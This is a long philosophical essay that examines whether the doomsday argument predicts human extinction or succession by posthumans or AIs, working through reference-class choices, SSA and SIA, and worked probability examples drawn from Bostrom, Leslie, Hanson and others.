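# Does the doomsday argument predict posthuman or AI succession rather than extinction?

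## The doomsday argument and the reply that humans may change instead of dying out

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live, based on a person's birth rank, or place in the order of all human births. Someone alive today has a rank of about 60 billion by the count in the older literature, and a higher one by recent estimates. Such a rank would be ordinary if humanity ended within a few centuries, but extremely early if humanity spread through the galaxy and lasted for millions of years, because nearly everyone who ever lived would then have a far higher rank. Defenders conclude that our rank is evidence for the smaller total number of humans.

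The astrophysicist Brandon Carter first presented the argument some forty years ago at a meeting in Cambridge but did not publish it, as he recalls in *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter 2022). The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and defended it at length in his book *The End of the World* (1996). The argument is named after the most obvious way for the series of human births to end, which is that everyone dies. The series could also end if AIs took our place, or if our descendants became posthumans, beings whom evolution or technology has changed so much that they may no longer count as human. Here, "extinction" means that the human series ends with no successors, and "succession" means that it ends but posthumans or AIs carry on. Whether the argument favours extinction over succession depends on some details of how it works.

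### Two urns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduces the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You do not know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if the left urn is the small one, and one in a million if it is the large one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, weights each hypothesis by its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. If both hypotheses were equally likely before the draw, the probability that the left urn holds ten balls is now 99.999%.

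Bostrom argues that drawing number 7 is evidence for the small urn because the draw could have gone differently. On the large-urn hypothesis, a ball above 10 was almost certain, and a ball numbered 500,000 would have settled the question in favour of the large urn. On his account, it does not matter that any particular number was improbable.

Carter and Leslie replace the urns with two possible human histories and the balls with people. This needs a justification, since you were not actually drawn at random from a group of people. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom identifies the step that needs justifying. The argument assumes that, if a hypothesis is true, your chance of having a given birth rank is one divided by the number of observers who would exist. This step relies on what he calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should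 reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual members of your reference class. Your reference class is whatever set of beings you should treat yourself as a random member of. In the simplest presentations, it is the set of all past, present and future humans.

In an early paper, Bostrom answers the objection that your rank isn't news because you have always known roughly when you live. He imagines an amnesia chamber in which you have forgotten your rank and think it equally likely that few or many humans will ever live. If you then learned that your rank exceeds the smaller total, you would know that the larger total is correct. To be consistent, learning that your rank fits both totals must raise the probability of the smaller one. He argues that it doesn't matter when you learned your rank, only whether you ever took it fully into account.

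He was less sure of this six years later. In *The Doomsday Argument*, chapter 6 of *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), he looks for a state of ignorance that would commit a sceptic to the required probabilities, does not find one, and leaves the question open. He also says he thinks the argument fails, though not for the reasons most people give. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rival to SSA, your existence is evidence for a larger number of observers, which would cancel the shift completely.

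### Leslie's version, premise by premise

Leslie's form of the argument starts with prior probabilities for different totals, which come from ordinary evidence about war, disease, asteroids, technology and so on. It then uses SSA to calculate the chance of having your birth rank given each total, and Bayes' theorem to update the prior probabilities.

Bostrom's chapter works an example with only two possible totals, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Someone fairly confident about the future might give the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger 95%. Their rank is 60 billion. By SSA the chance of exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, a thousand times less. So the posterior probability of the smaller total is

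(0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion).

Multiplying top and bottom by 200 trillion gives 50 ÷ 50.95, so the probability of this outcome rises from 5% to about 98%.

Any birth rank up to 200 billion gives the same answer, because it is possible under both hypotheses. The disagreement between older and newer estimates of past births therefore doesn't affect this example. The answer does depend on the ratio of the two totals and on the priors. If the larger total were 2 trillion and the priors stayed the same, the posterior for the smaller total would be only 34%. If Bostrom's totals stayed the same but the prior for the smaller one were 0.1%, its posterior would be 50%. With a prior of 0.001%, it would be about 1%.

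For this reason Leslie insists that the argument does not prove that doom is imminent. It shifts our estimate away from whatever other evidence suggests, and someone who began with overwhelming confidence in a long future can keep much of it. In *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), he writes that people who accept the argument will re-estimate the threats to humankind, and he hoped they would then work harder to reduce them through better precautions, which would change the priors.

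The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who found a version of the argument independently, did not use priors. He reasoned that if we observe humanity at a random point in the sequence of all human births, then with 95% confidence the number of future births is between 1/39 and 39 times the number of past births, or between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion. Bostrom rejects this argument as it stands because we have plenty of other information about how long humans will last. Someone with explosives in a truck and a plan to destroy Stonehenge tonight, for example, should not estimate how long it will last from its age. Leslie's version, which is the one at issue here, can take such information into account.

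All these totals count births, and converting them into dates requires assuming a birth rate. Bostrom supposes, for illustration, a steady population of 12 billion people who live about 80 years each. That is 150 million births a year, so the 140 billion births remaining on his "doom soon" hypothesis would take more than nine centuries. With a population a thousand times smaller, they would take more than nine hundred thousand years. Carter makes the same point in his 2022 retrospect. He expects roughly as many future humans as past ones, about a hundred billion, but leaves open whether they will come as a large population that ends catastrophically within a few generations or as a much smaller one that lasts far longer. On his account, a sudden catastrophe "can be avoided only if" the population shrinks enough in the long run. He does not consider that the count might stop because the people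 then living are no longer human.

### What the reply claims

Leslie's calculation does not depend on how the series of humans ends. Suppose that in one world an asteroid kills everybody after 200 billion births, and in another posthumans follow the 200-billionth human and flourish for a billion years. If the reference class holds only humans, a birth rank of 60 billion is equally probable in both worlds. The rank is evidence that the total number of humans is small, but not evidence about whether extinction or succession by posthumans makes it small. The reply therefore accepts the probability shift but disputes the name "doomsday".

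Bostrom's chapter gives the reply as one of four conclusions that a person could draw, other than that humankind will probably die out soon, even if the argument were basically correct:

- The prior probability of an early end is so low that long survival remains likely after the shift.
- The population falls, so that a modest number of births stretches over a very long time.
- Humans evolve, or re-engineer themselves, into posthumans who belong in a different reference class.
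- There will be infinitely many humans, in which case it is unclear what the argument amounts to, since everyone would in some sense be infinitely early.

He concludes that the argument is better stated as a disjunction of these possibilities than as the claim that doom will probably strike soon. Of the four, low priors and a falling population are compatible with counting all our descendants, provided the priors are low enough or the future population is small enough. The posthuman conclusion requires excluding some descendants from the count, so it is only as strong as the case for excluding them.

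He says only that, if posthumans fall outside the reference class, the argument would show that the transition will probably happen "before there have been vastly more humans than have lived to date." This puts a loose, probabilistic upper limit on the number of human births before the change, but it gives no year. It also gives no reason to think that posthumans will ever exist. Someone who thought a posthuman future impossible before hearing the argument should still think so afterwards, and should take a small total number of humans to mean extinction. The quoted sentence is about humans who turn into something else. Applying it to AIs that displace us without descending from us biologically goes beyond what it says, though the extension is natural enough, because such AIs would also lie outside a class of humans.

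### Where the reply came from

Leslie did not make this reply, though he discussed some of the ideas it uses. In a 1990 article, he described the long future that the argument makes less probable as one in which the human race survives "no doubt in evolutionary much modified form", perhaps in colonies across many galaxies. He was counting the modified descendants as part of the human race, so their evolution would not avoid the argument's conclusion. He was more permissive in *The End of the World* (1996, p. 260), where he allowed that one might count descendants with three arms or "with godlike intelligence" as genuinely human, or might equally refuse to, depending on which future one wants to ask about. He was answering the objection that "human" is too vague a word for the argument to use. He did not say that refusing would make the argument's conclusion less bleak, and two pages earlier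 he had suggested that the choice hardly matters for the next few centuries, because machines that people would call human were unlikely to arrive in that time.

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond present human limits, quickly took up the problem on the Extropians mailing list. The argument makes a future with enormous numbers of enhanced or artificial minds improbable if those minds count. Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Midpoint of history?*, looked for a future consistent with the argument and acceptable to an Extropian. He proposed that almost everyone in it might be a "mental descendant" of somebody alive now or soon, with memories reaching back to the present. Unlike the posthuman reply, which sets later minds apart from us, this proposal ties them to us. Bostrom (1997), in *The Doomsday argument*, told the same list that the argument was potentially a refutation of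 "the core of the transhumanist world-view".

His *Investigations* paper, dated 1996, does raise the prospect that we will change into something else or replace ourselves with computers, our "mind children" in the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase. He treats this as a difficulty, because if nobody has settled whether such beings are "people", the conclusion that there will be few people is too vague to be of much practical use.

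On 14 August 1998, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998) that even if the argument is valid, it suggests "change" and not necessarily "doom". Creatures like us, he wrote, might cease to exist "because their descendants are different, but not destroyed." This was the first objection on his list but not the one he relied on most, and he also rejected the argument's basic assumption. An earlier message in a neighbouring thread had already suggested "some kind of loophole for the transhumanist" if postbiological minds are fundamentally different from biological ones. On the same day as Hanson's message, Bostrom (1998) remarked in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding such minds for being too different.

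Bostrom answered Hanson (1998) the next day. He suspected that the "metamorphosis" reading was a viable rival to the doom reading, "but it is by no means obvious", and said that whether it was even possible depended on the right solution to the reference class problem. Two weeks later, Hanson repeated his point in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998) and added that defenders often reply that a valid reference class is something like all intelligent creatures, so if our descendants are numerous, they are unlikely to be intelligent. At the end of that month, in *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument*, Bostrom (1998) called the question of what the class should include, and whether posthumans belong in it, "perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning." The cautious sentence in *Anthropic Bias* followed in 2002.

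A more elaborate version of the reply appeared later in Paul Franceschi's *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2009). He represents our subspecies as red balls in an urn and a more advanced successor, *Homo sapiens supersapiens*, as green balls that someone may add after the draw. The red balls can run out early while the combined stock of red and green lasts. He distinguishes four cases, according to whether the argument works for our own subspecies and whether a successor appears. Only one of them, an early end with no successor, is frightening. He gives each case a probability of one quarter, so the three reassuring cases together have a probability of three quarters. These probabilities are much weaker than the distinction between the cases, because he assigns them by a principle of indifference, for want of any reason to prefer one case to another, and uses no evidence about the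 prospects of a successor species.

Bostrom's undated *FAQ* on the argument defines doomsday as the moment after which no more beings in our reference class exist. If the class includes humans but not their successors, that moment could be the start of a posthuman age, which Bostrom would welcome. If the class also includes successors, our birth rank is evidence against there being many of them, and Bostrom takes the argument to imply the extinction of all intelligent life. The reply therefore depends on what our birth rank implies about the future when successors are excluded from the class, and on whether there is a good reason to exclude them.

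## What the argument implies when successors are counted and when they are not

Call a reference class narrow if it holds humans but not their posthuman or AI successors, and broad if it holds both. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. It borrows Bostrom's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, and allows only three futures:

- Extinction: 200 billion humans live, and nothing succeeds them.
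- Succession: 200 billion humans live, followed by 200 trillion successors.
- Continuation: 200 trillion humans live.

Suppose each future has a prior probability of one third and your birth rank is 60 billion. Under SSA, the probability of having that rank is one divided by the size of the class. If the class is narrow, this is 1 in 200 billion for both extinction and succession, and 1 in 200 trillion for continuation. If the class is broad, the successors count too, so the figure for succession falls to 1 in 200.2 trillion while the other two stay the same. Bayes' theorem then gives these posterior probabilities:

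| Future | Prior | Narrow class | Broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 33.3% | 49.98% | 99.8% |
| Succession | 33.3% | 49.98% | 0.1% |
| Continuation | 33.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

With the narrow class, the argument doesn't change the ratio of succession to extinction. If you started with 9% for extinction, 1% for succession and 90% for continuation, it would raise extinction to about 89% and succession to about 10%. So the argument is compatible with succession but doesn't predict it. Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), likewise allows that civilisation need not die off soon if future people are "radically different superhumans".

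If the reference class is broad enough to include our successors, the doomsday argument counts against succession about as strongly as it counts against humanity's continuation. In a 1998 message replying to Hanson, Bostrom likewise inferred that postbiological minds, if they belong to our reference class, don't vastly outnumber biological ones.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give a formula that separates the two effects. Their example is the species *Homo sapiens* within the genus *Homo*, but it works equally well for humans within a class that includes successors:

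1/(size of the broad class) = (fraction of the broad class that is human) × 1/(number of humans).

The last term is the ordinary doomsday shift towards fewer humans. The fraction adds a shift towards futures in which humans make up most of the class. It equals 1 for extinction and continuation but 1/1001 for succession, which accounts for the whole difference between the two columns in the table. Brewer and colleagues also require the class to be broad enough to cover the question being asked. By that rule, anyone comparing succession with extinction would have to count the successors.

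The percentages deserve less trust than the direction of the shifts, because they depend on allowing only three futures. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz spreads the prior evenly over every total from 1 to 10^100 humans. The posterior probability of each total is then inversely proportional to its size. A total of exactly 100 billion is a thousand times more probable than a total of exactly 100 trillion, but there are vastly more large totals than small ones, so most of the probability stays on enormous populations. Bostrom finds uniform priors of this kind implausible. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he says a total between 100 billion and 500 billion humans is much more probable than one in a similarly wide range just above 10^20.

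### How many successors there are, and how long they live

The broad class makes succession improbable only if there are many successors. If 20 billion successors follow the 200 billion humans, the class has 220 billion members, compared with 200 billion if humans die out without successors. Your rank then favours extinction by a factor of only 220/200, or 1.1. With the same equal priors as before, the probability is about 52% for extinction and 48% for succession. Someone who counts posthumans can therefore still expect a posthuman future, provided it has few individuals.

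A future with few individuals could still be large and long. In *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called timtyler wrote that the argument does not predict doom, "merely the absence of births". If future creatures spread by growing instead of reproducing, births could stop in some of the very best futures. Another commenter, DanielLC, replied that the reference class should consist of "person-moments", not people. He argued that someone is twice as likely to find themselves aged 20 if they are about to die as if they will live to 40. Timtyler objected that this assumed ageing, and DanielLC denied that it did.

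Bostrom's *Invalid Objections* chapter has a better answer to the example of the 20-year-old. You know roughly how long other people live, and once you include their moments in the reference class, the shift towards an early death disappears. Most moments belong to long lives, so having a moment suggests that your life is a long one, and this cancels the evidence from being young. But we have no comparable records of how long posthumans live, so this answer does not stop DanielLC's general point from applying to a future of very long-lived successors.

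These units are usually called observer-moments, short stretches of one observer's experience. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, adopts them from Bostrom for much the same reason as DanielLC. He observes that if humanity achieved immortality and stopped having children, the doomsday argument's conclusion about births could be correct even though humanity survived. He thinks it would be "obviously unfair" to count mortal and immortal observers in the same way. Instead, he multiplies the number of observers alive at each time by the average rate at which they have observer-moments, and adds up the results over the civilisation's history.

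Counting moments instead of individuals makes no difference if every life contains the same number of moments, but it matters a great deal if successors live much longer than we do. Suppose that humans live 80 years each and the 20 billion successors live 80,000 years each, experiencing moments at the same rate. Each successor counts as much as a thousand humans, so together they count as much as 20 trillion human lives. Your present moment is then 101 times more probable if humans die out than if these successors follow. With the same equal priors, the probability of extinction is about 99% and that of succession about 1%. Human lives have actually been shorter than 80 years on average, which makes succession even less probable.

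Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it. He does this because animals greatly outnumber humans, so being human is a remarkable coincidence if every conscious animal counts equally. It may not be if larger minds count for more, though he admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for the difference in numbers. On his weighting, a single superintelligent AI could dominate the reference class as easily as a large population could, so the argument would apply even if there were few successors. He concludes that we will probably not create superintelligent AI. This conclusion also assumes that such AIs would be conscious and that creating one would lead to their dominating the total amount of conscious experience.

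Someone could accept Pereira's weighting and give up the first assumption instead. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, argues along these lines. If only conscious beings belong in the reference class, 200 trillion unconscious AIs add nothing to it. Your birth rank is then exactly as probable in a future with those AIs as in one where humanity goes extinct, so the argument would count against conscious successors but not unconscious ones.

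### Hanson's grid of possible worlds

A small model in Hanson's critique of 27 August 1998 tests the choice of class in a different way, by including creatures that came before us. He imagines universes with four places and five moments in time, giving twenty slots. Each slot holds a dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. There are four possible universes, with equal priors:

- Humans never evolve, and monkeys carry on.
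- One human appears at the third moment and dies out, and monkeys carry on.
- Humans appear and displace the monkeys, so that three human slots are filled, and then everything dies.
- The same three human slots are filled, and at the last moment posthumans occupy all four places.

You know only that you are a human at the third moment. This rules out the first universe and fits exactly one slot in each of the others. Hanson follows the doomsday argument's defenders and divides each universe's prior equally among its members of the reference class. If only humans count, the three remaining universes have one, three and three members, so your observation has weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The second universe, which he calls "doom soon", gets 60%. If posthumans also count, the last universe has seven members instead of three. Hanson gives 72% for doom soon, but his formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), comes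 to 68%. If monkeys count as well, the universes have eight, six and ten members, and doom soon gets 32%.

His text reports only the figures for doom soon. The same weights give the shares of the other two universes:

| Reference class | Humans die out soon | Humans displace monkeys, then die | Posthumans follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Humans and posthumans | 68% | 23% | 10% |
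| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 32% | 43% | 26% |

With the narrow class of only humans (first row), the universe with posthumans and the one where humans displace the monkeys and then die out stay equally likely, because they contain equally many humans. Adding posthumans to the class halves the posthuman universe's probability. But adding monkeys too raises it to 26%, higher than if only humans counted, because the universe where humans die out soon contains many monkeys and so no longer has the fewest class members. A larger class lowers the posthuman universe's probability only if the extra members are concentrated in futures where posthumans exist.

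Hanson prefers a prior that ignores categories such as "human" and "posthuman". He spreads probability equally over all 80 combinations of a universe and a slot, as if you could have been a rock. Each of the three remaining universes has one slot that fits what you know, so each gets a probability of one third, the same as if you had not treated yourself as a random observer. He acknowledges that this prior is hard to apply to universes with different numbers of slots, and that if an infinity of humans has any prior probability, you become certain that you live in an infinite universe.

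### Why SIA leaves nothing to reinterpret

Hanson's slot prior works much like SIA. If you know only that you are human, it gives more probability to universes with more humans, and learning your position then removes that increase. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the general calculation. He multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts, because more observers means more chances for you to exist. He then multiplies by the probability of your birth rank, which is one divided by the same number. The two factors cancel, so every hypothesis returns to its prior probability.

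SIA cancels the doomsday argument's shift whether or not successors are counted. In the example of the three futures, if successors are counted, SIA first raises succession and continuation to about 50% each and lowers extinction to 0.05%. If they are not, it first raises continuation to 99.8% and lowers succession and extinction to 0.1% each. In both cases, updating on your birth rank then returns each future to one third.

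Olum makes the same point using chimpanzees. God flips a coin. He creates ten humans whatever the result, and if the coin lands tails he also creates 990 chimpanzees. You find that you are one of the humans. Under SSA, the probability of heads is about 99% if chimpanzees are in your reference class and 50% if they aren't. Under SIA it is 50% in both cases. Olum finds it strange that SSA makes the answer depend on the mental capacities of chimpanzees when you already know you are not one. The dispute between the narrow and broad classes is the same problem with posthumans in place of chimpanzees.

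So if SIA is correct, there is no prediction of a small human total for the posthuman reply to reinterpret as succession, and the probability of succession depends only on ordinary evidence. Bostrom's *Investigations* describes SIA as a way to avoid changing our minds "about the future of our species and its robotic descendants".

Whether to accept SIA depends on how you should treat the fact that you exist. Olum imagines a large pool of experimental subjects. An experimenter flips a coin and puts ten of them in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them at random, being picked makes tails 99% probable, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms lowers that to 50%. If she had guaranteed you a place, being picked would leave the odds even, and a low room number would make heads 99% probable. Olum thinks our existence is like the random draw.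 Everyone in a room can reason as though they had been picked at random, but at most ten people could have been guaranteed a place.

The main problem with SIA is that it makes you certain there are infinitely many observers if you gave that possibility any nonzero prior probability. Bostrom told Hanson in August 1998 that he once thought SIA refuted the doomsday argument, but that this problem and others had changed his mind. By the time of the *Invalid Objections* chapter, he rejected SIA outright. He argued that you cannot settle whether the universe is infinite by "leaning back in your armchair" and noticing that you exist. He also gave a finite version of the problem, in which a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories, because one implies a trillion times more observers and so must be about a trillion times more probable.

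Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories are otherwise equally credible. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the extra weight SIA gives it. This helps his case only if the penalty is limited to cosmological theories, because lowering the prior of each human future in proportion to its population would bring back the doomsday shift.

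Rejecting SIA also creates problems. Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Without SIA, he argues, people who otherwise expect an enormous future population should expect a 47. With Bostrom's totals, the probability would rise from 2% to about 95%. The narrow class partly avoids this result, though Adelstein does not calculate that case. If the alternative to destruction is that posthumans take over after the same 200 billion humans, the probability stays at 2% with the narrow class but rises to about 95% with a broad class that includes 200 trillion posthumans.

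Some researchers have also recently denied that your existence supplies the extra factor SIA needs. Brewer and colleagues start from the probability that somebody exists with exactly your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank. Only one person in each history can have that rank, so this probability does not grow with the number of humans. They then multiply by the probability that you are that person, which is one divided by the size of the reference class, so the doomsday shift remains. They are modifying the method in Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, which stops after the first step and so avoids the shift without needing a reference class.

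### Aliens, and why we aren't posthuman ones

Even without SIA, other intelligent species could weaken the argument. Bostrom's *Invalid Objections* chapter supposes we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Almost all observers would belong to the large civilisations, so being an observer would suggest that ours is large. Our early position within it would be equally strong evidence that ours is small. The two would cancel, leaving us with the ordinary evidence about our prospects. But they cancel only if we know the proportion of civilisations that stay small. If we merely suspect that aliens exist, our early position is evidence that more civilisations stay small than we thought, and that ours will probably be one of them.

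Hanson raised aliens as an objection in August 1998. Bostrom replied that the fact that we are not posthumans suggests there will not have been many alien posthumans. He argued that either there are few alien species, in which case they hardly weaken the argument, or there are many but nearly all go extinct before becoming posthuman. In the second case, he asked why we should expect to be different.

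This answer requires a broad reference class. If posthumans of any species fall outside it, our not being posthuman is no evidence about how many of them there are. Even with a broad class, our not being posthuman is evidence about the number of posthumans, or of their observer-moments, and not directly about how many species become posthuman. A galaxy in which most species became small populations of fairly short-lived posthumans would fit our being human nearly as well as one in which most species died out.

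## Which beings belong in the reference class

Leslie thought the choice of reference class was largely up to us. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explains this view by adding colours to the urn analogy. Suppose you want to know how many red balls an urn holds, but red shades into pink and purple. You decide which shades to count, check whether the ball you drew has one of them, and calculate as before. Someone who counts everything from faint pink to dark purple isn't mistaken, because they are asking a different question. Leslie therefore allowed people to count much-altered descendants or leave them out.

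If Leslie were right, the posthuman reply would be easy to defend, because anyone curious only about humans could use a reference class of humans alone. Bostrom's counterexample is a person with haemophilia who wants to know how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. Following Leslie, she counts the haemophiliacs born before her and treats herself as a random member of the class. Bostrom thinks this seems sensible only because we assume that haemophiliacs will remain a roughly constant share of humanity. Suppose instead that a therapy might remove the condition from the gene pool long before our species ends. Her early place among haemophiliacs would be less surprising if the therapy worked, so Leslie's view implies that she has evidence it will work, which Bostrom thinks she does not.

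The posthuman reply has the same structure, with "human" in place of "haemophiliac" and the change into posthumans in place of the cure. If you exclude posthumans only because you are asking about humans, your birth rank gives you no more reason to expect that change than a haemophiliac's gives her to expect a cure. Excluding posthumans from the reference class therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on which question is being asked.

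Leslie knew that some reference classes seem to give absurd results. If your class is everyone born in the same week as you or later, you are certain to be among its first members, and the argument implies that humanity is about to end. He proposed adjusting the priors, a remedy he credited to Carter. Anyone who knew human history would give a tiny prior probability to humanity ending in that particular week, so the conclusion would not be alarming.

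Bostrom replies that the ordinary evidence about our prospects is the same whichever class you use, but the size of the shift differs from class to class, so one prior can offset at most one of these shifts. He imagines someone who is convinced that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and who gives a 25% prior to that happening before 2100. To use invented numbers, suppose an end before 2100 means a total of 70 billion humans instead of 700 billion, and 3 billion people who know about Crick and Watson instead of 300 billion. Using the class of humans raises the probability of an end before 2100 from 25% to 77%, and using the class of people who know about Crick and Watson raises it to 97%.

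### Five possible criteria

Bostrom's *Investigations* lists five criteria that might decide who is in the class. He does not apply them to posthumans and AIs one by one, but it is fairly clear how most of them would apply:

| Who counts | Posthumans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Those who actually think about the doomsday argument | Only if it still interests them | Only if they think about it |
| Those who could understand it | Yes | Yes, if they are capable enough |
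| Those who have an idea of their place in human history | Probably | Probably |
| Those who are self-aware | Yes | Disputed |
| Those who are conscious | Almost certainly | Disputed |

Being human is not one of the five criteria, and none of them gives a class that contains all humans and nobody else. Only the first might exclude posthumans, but it would also exclude nearly everyone who has lived so far, so your rank would be far below 60 billion. Bostrom notes that, on this criterion, the conclusion might only be that people will stop thinking about the argument, which could happen for many reasons.

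AIs are harder to place. If consciousness is the criterion, they count only if they are conscious, which nobody has settled, though Leslie doubted that computers would be. Bostrom's reasons for excluding rocks show why this matters. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, chapter 4 of *Anthropic Bias*, he imagines a coin toss that determines whether a rock appears in the room next to yours. He excludes the rock because it can't bet or be wrong, so counting it wouldn't help anyone bet better, and because you could never be unsure whether you were the rock. Only the second reason would apply to an unconscious AI. It could place bets and lose them, but you could rule out being one because you are having an experience.

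A thought experiment of Leslie's in the same chapter can be turned into an argument for including posthumans. Experimenters plan to raise three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. You learn that you are in the experiment and are female. Leslie concludes that the large group is almost certainly female, because if everyone bet that the large group was of their own sex, five thousand would win and three would lose. Bostrom infers that men and women can belong to the same reference class, because if yours included only women, you could not infer anything from being female about which group was larger.

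Now suppose one group is human and the other posthuman. If everyone bets that the large group is of their own kind, five thousand still win and three lose. Someone who accepts Leslie's conclusion about the sexes therefore needs a reason to reject it here. There may be one, since Bostrom points out elsewhere in the chapter that a policy that wins most bets is not automatically rational for each person who follows it. He also lists posthumans and superintelligent computers as borderline cases, though he suggests that perhaps no mind is too clever to belong in the reference class.

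### Could you forget that you are human?

In 1998, the best test Bostrom could offer for a reference class was to imagine forgetting something about yourself. He told Hanson on 15 August that if you forgot your birthday, you would presumably give a probability of about 1/12 to having been born in March. This shows that you can treat yourself as a random member of a class of people born in different months. But you can't treat yourself as a random material object, because you could not forget everything except that you are one. Whatever remained would not be a rational being, and its opinions would not be yours.

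Hanson doubted that he could forget enough to wonder whether he was a Martian living on Hermes in 2200 and still be Robin Hanson. Bostrom admitted that the test of whether you could mistake yourself for another being "seems to gradually break down" in such cases. He said it sets only a lower bound, because it shows that beings you could mistake yourself for should be in the class, but not that all other beings should be out. Hanson answered that even if such deep amnesia were possible, he did not see why the beliefs of "that poor hypothetical creature" should matter to him. He wanted an explicit set of possible states with prior probabilities. Bostrom replied that Hanson's proposed set was incoherent because, in a world containing only an apple and a pear, it would require a fact about which of them was you.

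How this test applies to posthumans depends on how different they are from humans. You could probably forget enough to be unsure whether you were an ordinary human or one whose ageing had been cured. You might also be unsure whether you were a brain or a computer running an exact copy of one. In *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom describes replacing a person's neurons one at a time with microprocessors that do the same job. He says that if computation is what matters for having a mind, the person would continue to exist and notice no difference. But you could not be unsure whether you were a mind whose thoughts no human could have, and the test doesn't settle whether to count such a mind.

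In March 1999, Bostrom gave personal survival as a reason to include posthumans. He wrote that it seems harder to put them in a separate class if humans could "personally become" posthuman while remaining the same person. Transhumanists who hope to do so would have to exclude most of their own future lives in order to exclude posthumans. The argument does not apply to AIs built from scratch, because no human would have become one. By this argument, the narrow class is easier to reconcile with replacement by AIs than with the gradual transformation of living people.

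Hanson objected to broad classes for a different reason. He said defenders of the argument pick the most recent big increase in intelligence and then count anything "at least as smart as we are", which puts the boundary just below us. He thought it better to exclude smarter creatures as well as less intelligent ones, which would rule out most posthumans. But a class of creatures about as clever as we are is also defined by reference to us, and *Investigations* warns against defining a class by open or hidden reference to yourself, since you are then not a random member of it. Hanson's point counts against one way of including posthumans but does not justify excluding them.

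### Bostrom's later solution

By 2002, Bostrom had stopped looking for a single correct reference class. In chapter 10, he applies the self-sampling assumption to observer-moments instead of whole observers, and lets different moments, even those of the same person, have different reference classes.

He illustrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white. Each man spends an hour in the dark, not knowing the colour of his beard, and then an hour in the light. Each hour counts as one observer-moment.

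Suppose the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. If all the moments are in one class, yours is one of two moments if the coin landed tails and one of four if it landed heads. The probability of heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is the doomsday shift on a small scale. If moments of knowing you have a black beard instead form their own class, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because every moment in that class involves seeing a black beard, whichever way the coin landed. Bostrom defends separate classes by pointing out that, as well as learning your beard's colour, you have stopped being someone who doesn't know it, so you needn't simply update the probabilities you had in the dark.

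The example weakens his own argument from personal survival, because if one man's first and second hours can belong to different reference classes, so can the human and posthuman stages of one life.

Bostrom does not allow just any class. It can't contain only moments indistinguishable from your own. Suppose there are three people and two equally likely theories: on the first, two of them have black beards, and on the second, only one does. Finding that your beard is black should raise the probability of the first theory to 2/3, but it stays at 1/2 if only people with black beards count. For the same reason, astronomers with such narrow classes couldn't learn from their measurements in a universe big enough for someone to make every possible mistaken observation. Bostrom also suggests that irrelevant differences should not put two moments in different classes. He suspects that rational people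 could still disagree about the class within these limits, much as they can disagree about priors.

The book's final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, discusses the doomsday argument and calls it "a very strong assumption" that our distant descendants all belong to our reference class, since they may have different beliefs and concerns, and minds that run on different structures. It says nobody is rationally obliged to make that assumption. A footnote adds that the argument is stronger against a future with huge numbers of humans in states much like ours than against one in which humans survive in any form. This is close to what the posthuman reply needs, because it treats humans similar to us differently from very different successors.

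But the reasoning that lets you exclude posthumans may also let you exclude later humans. The men with beards are the same kind of creature and are separated by what they know about their situation. Anyone born after the 200-billionth human will know that humanity did not end at 200 billion, just as the man with the white beard knows that the coin landed heads. If that knowledge puts them in a different class, your class contains the same 200 billion people whether humanity stops there or continues. Your birth rank is then equally probable either way, so the doomsday shift disappears, and the argument no longer predicts a small human total that succession could explain.

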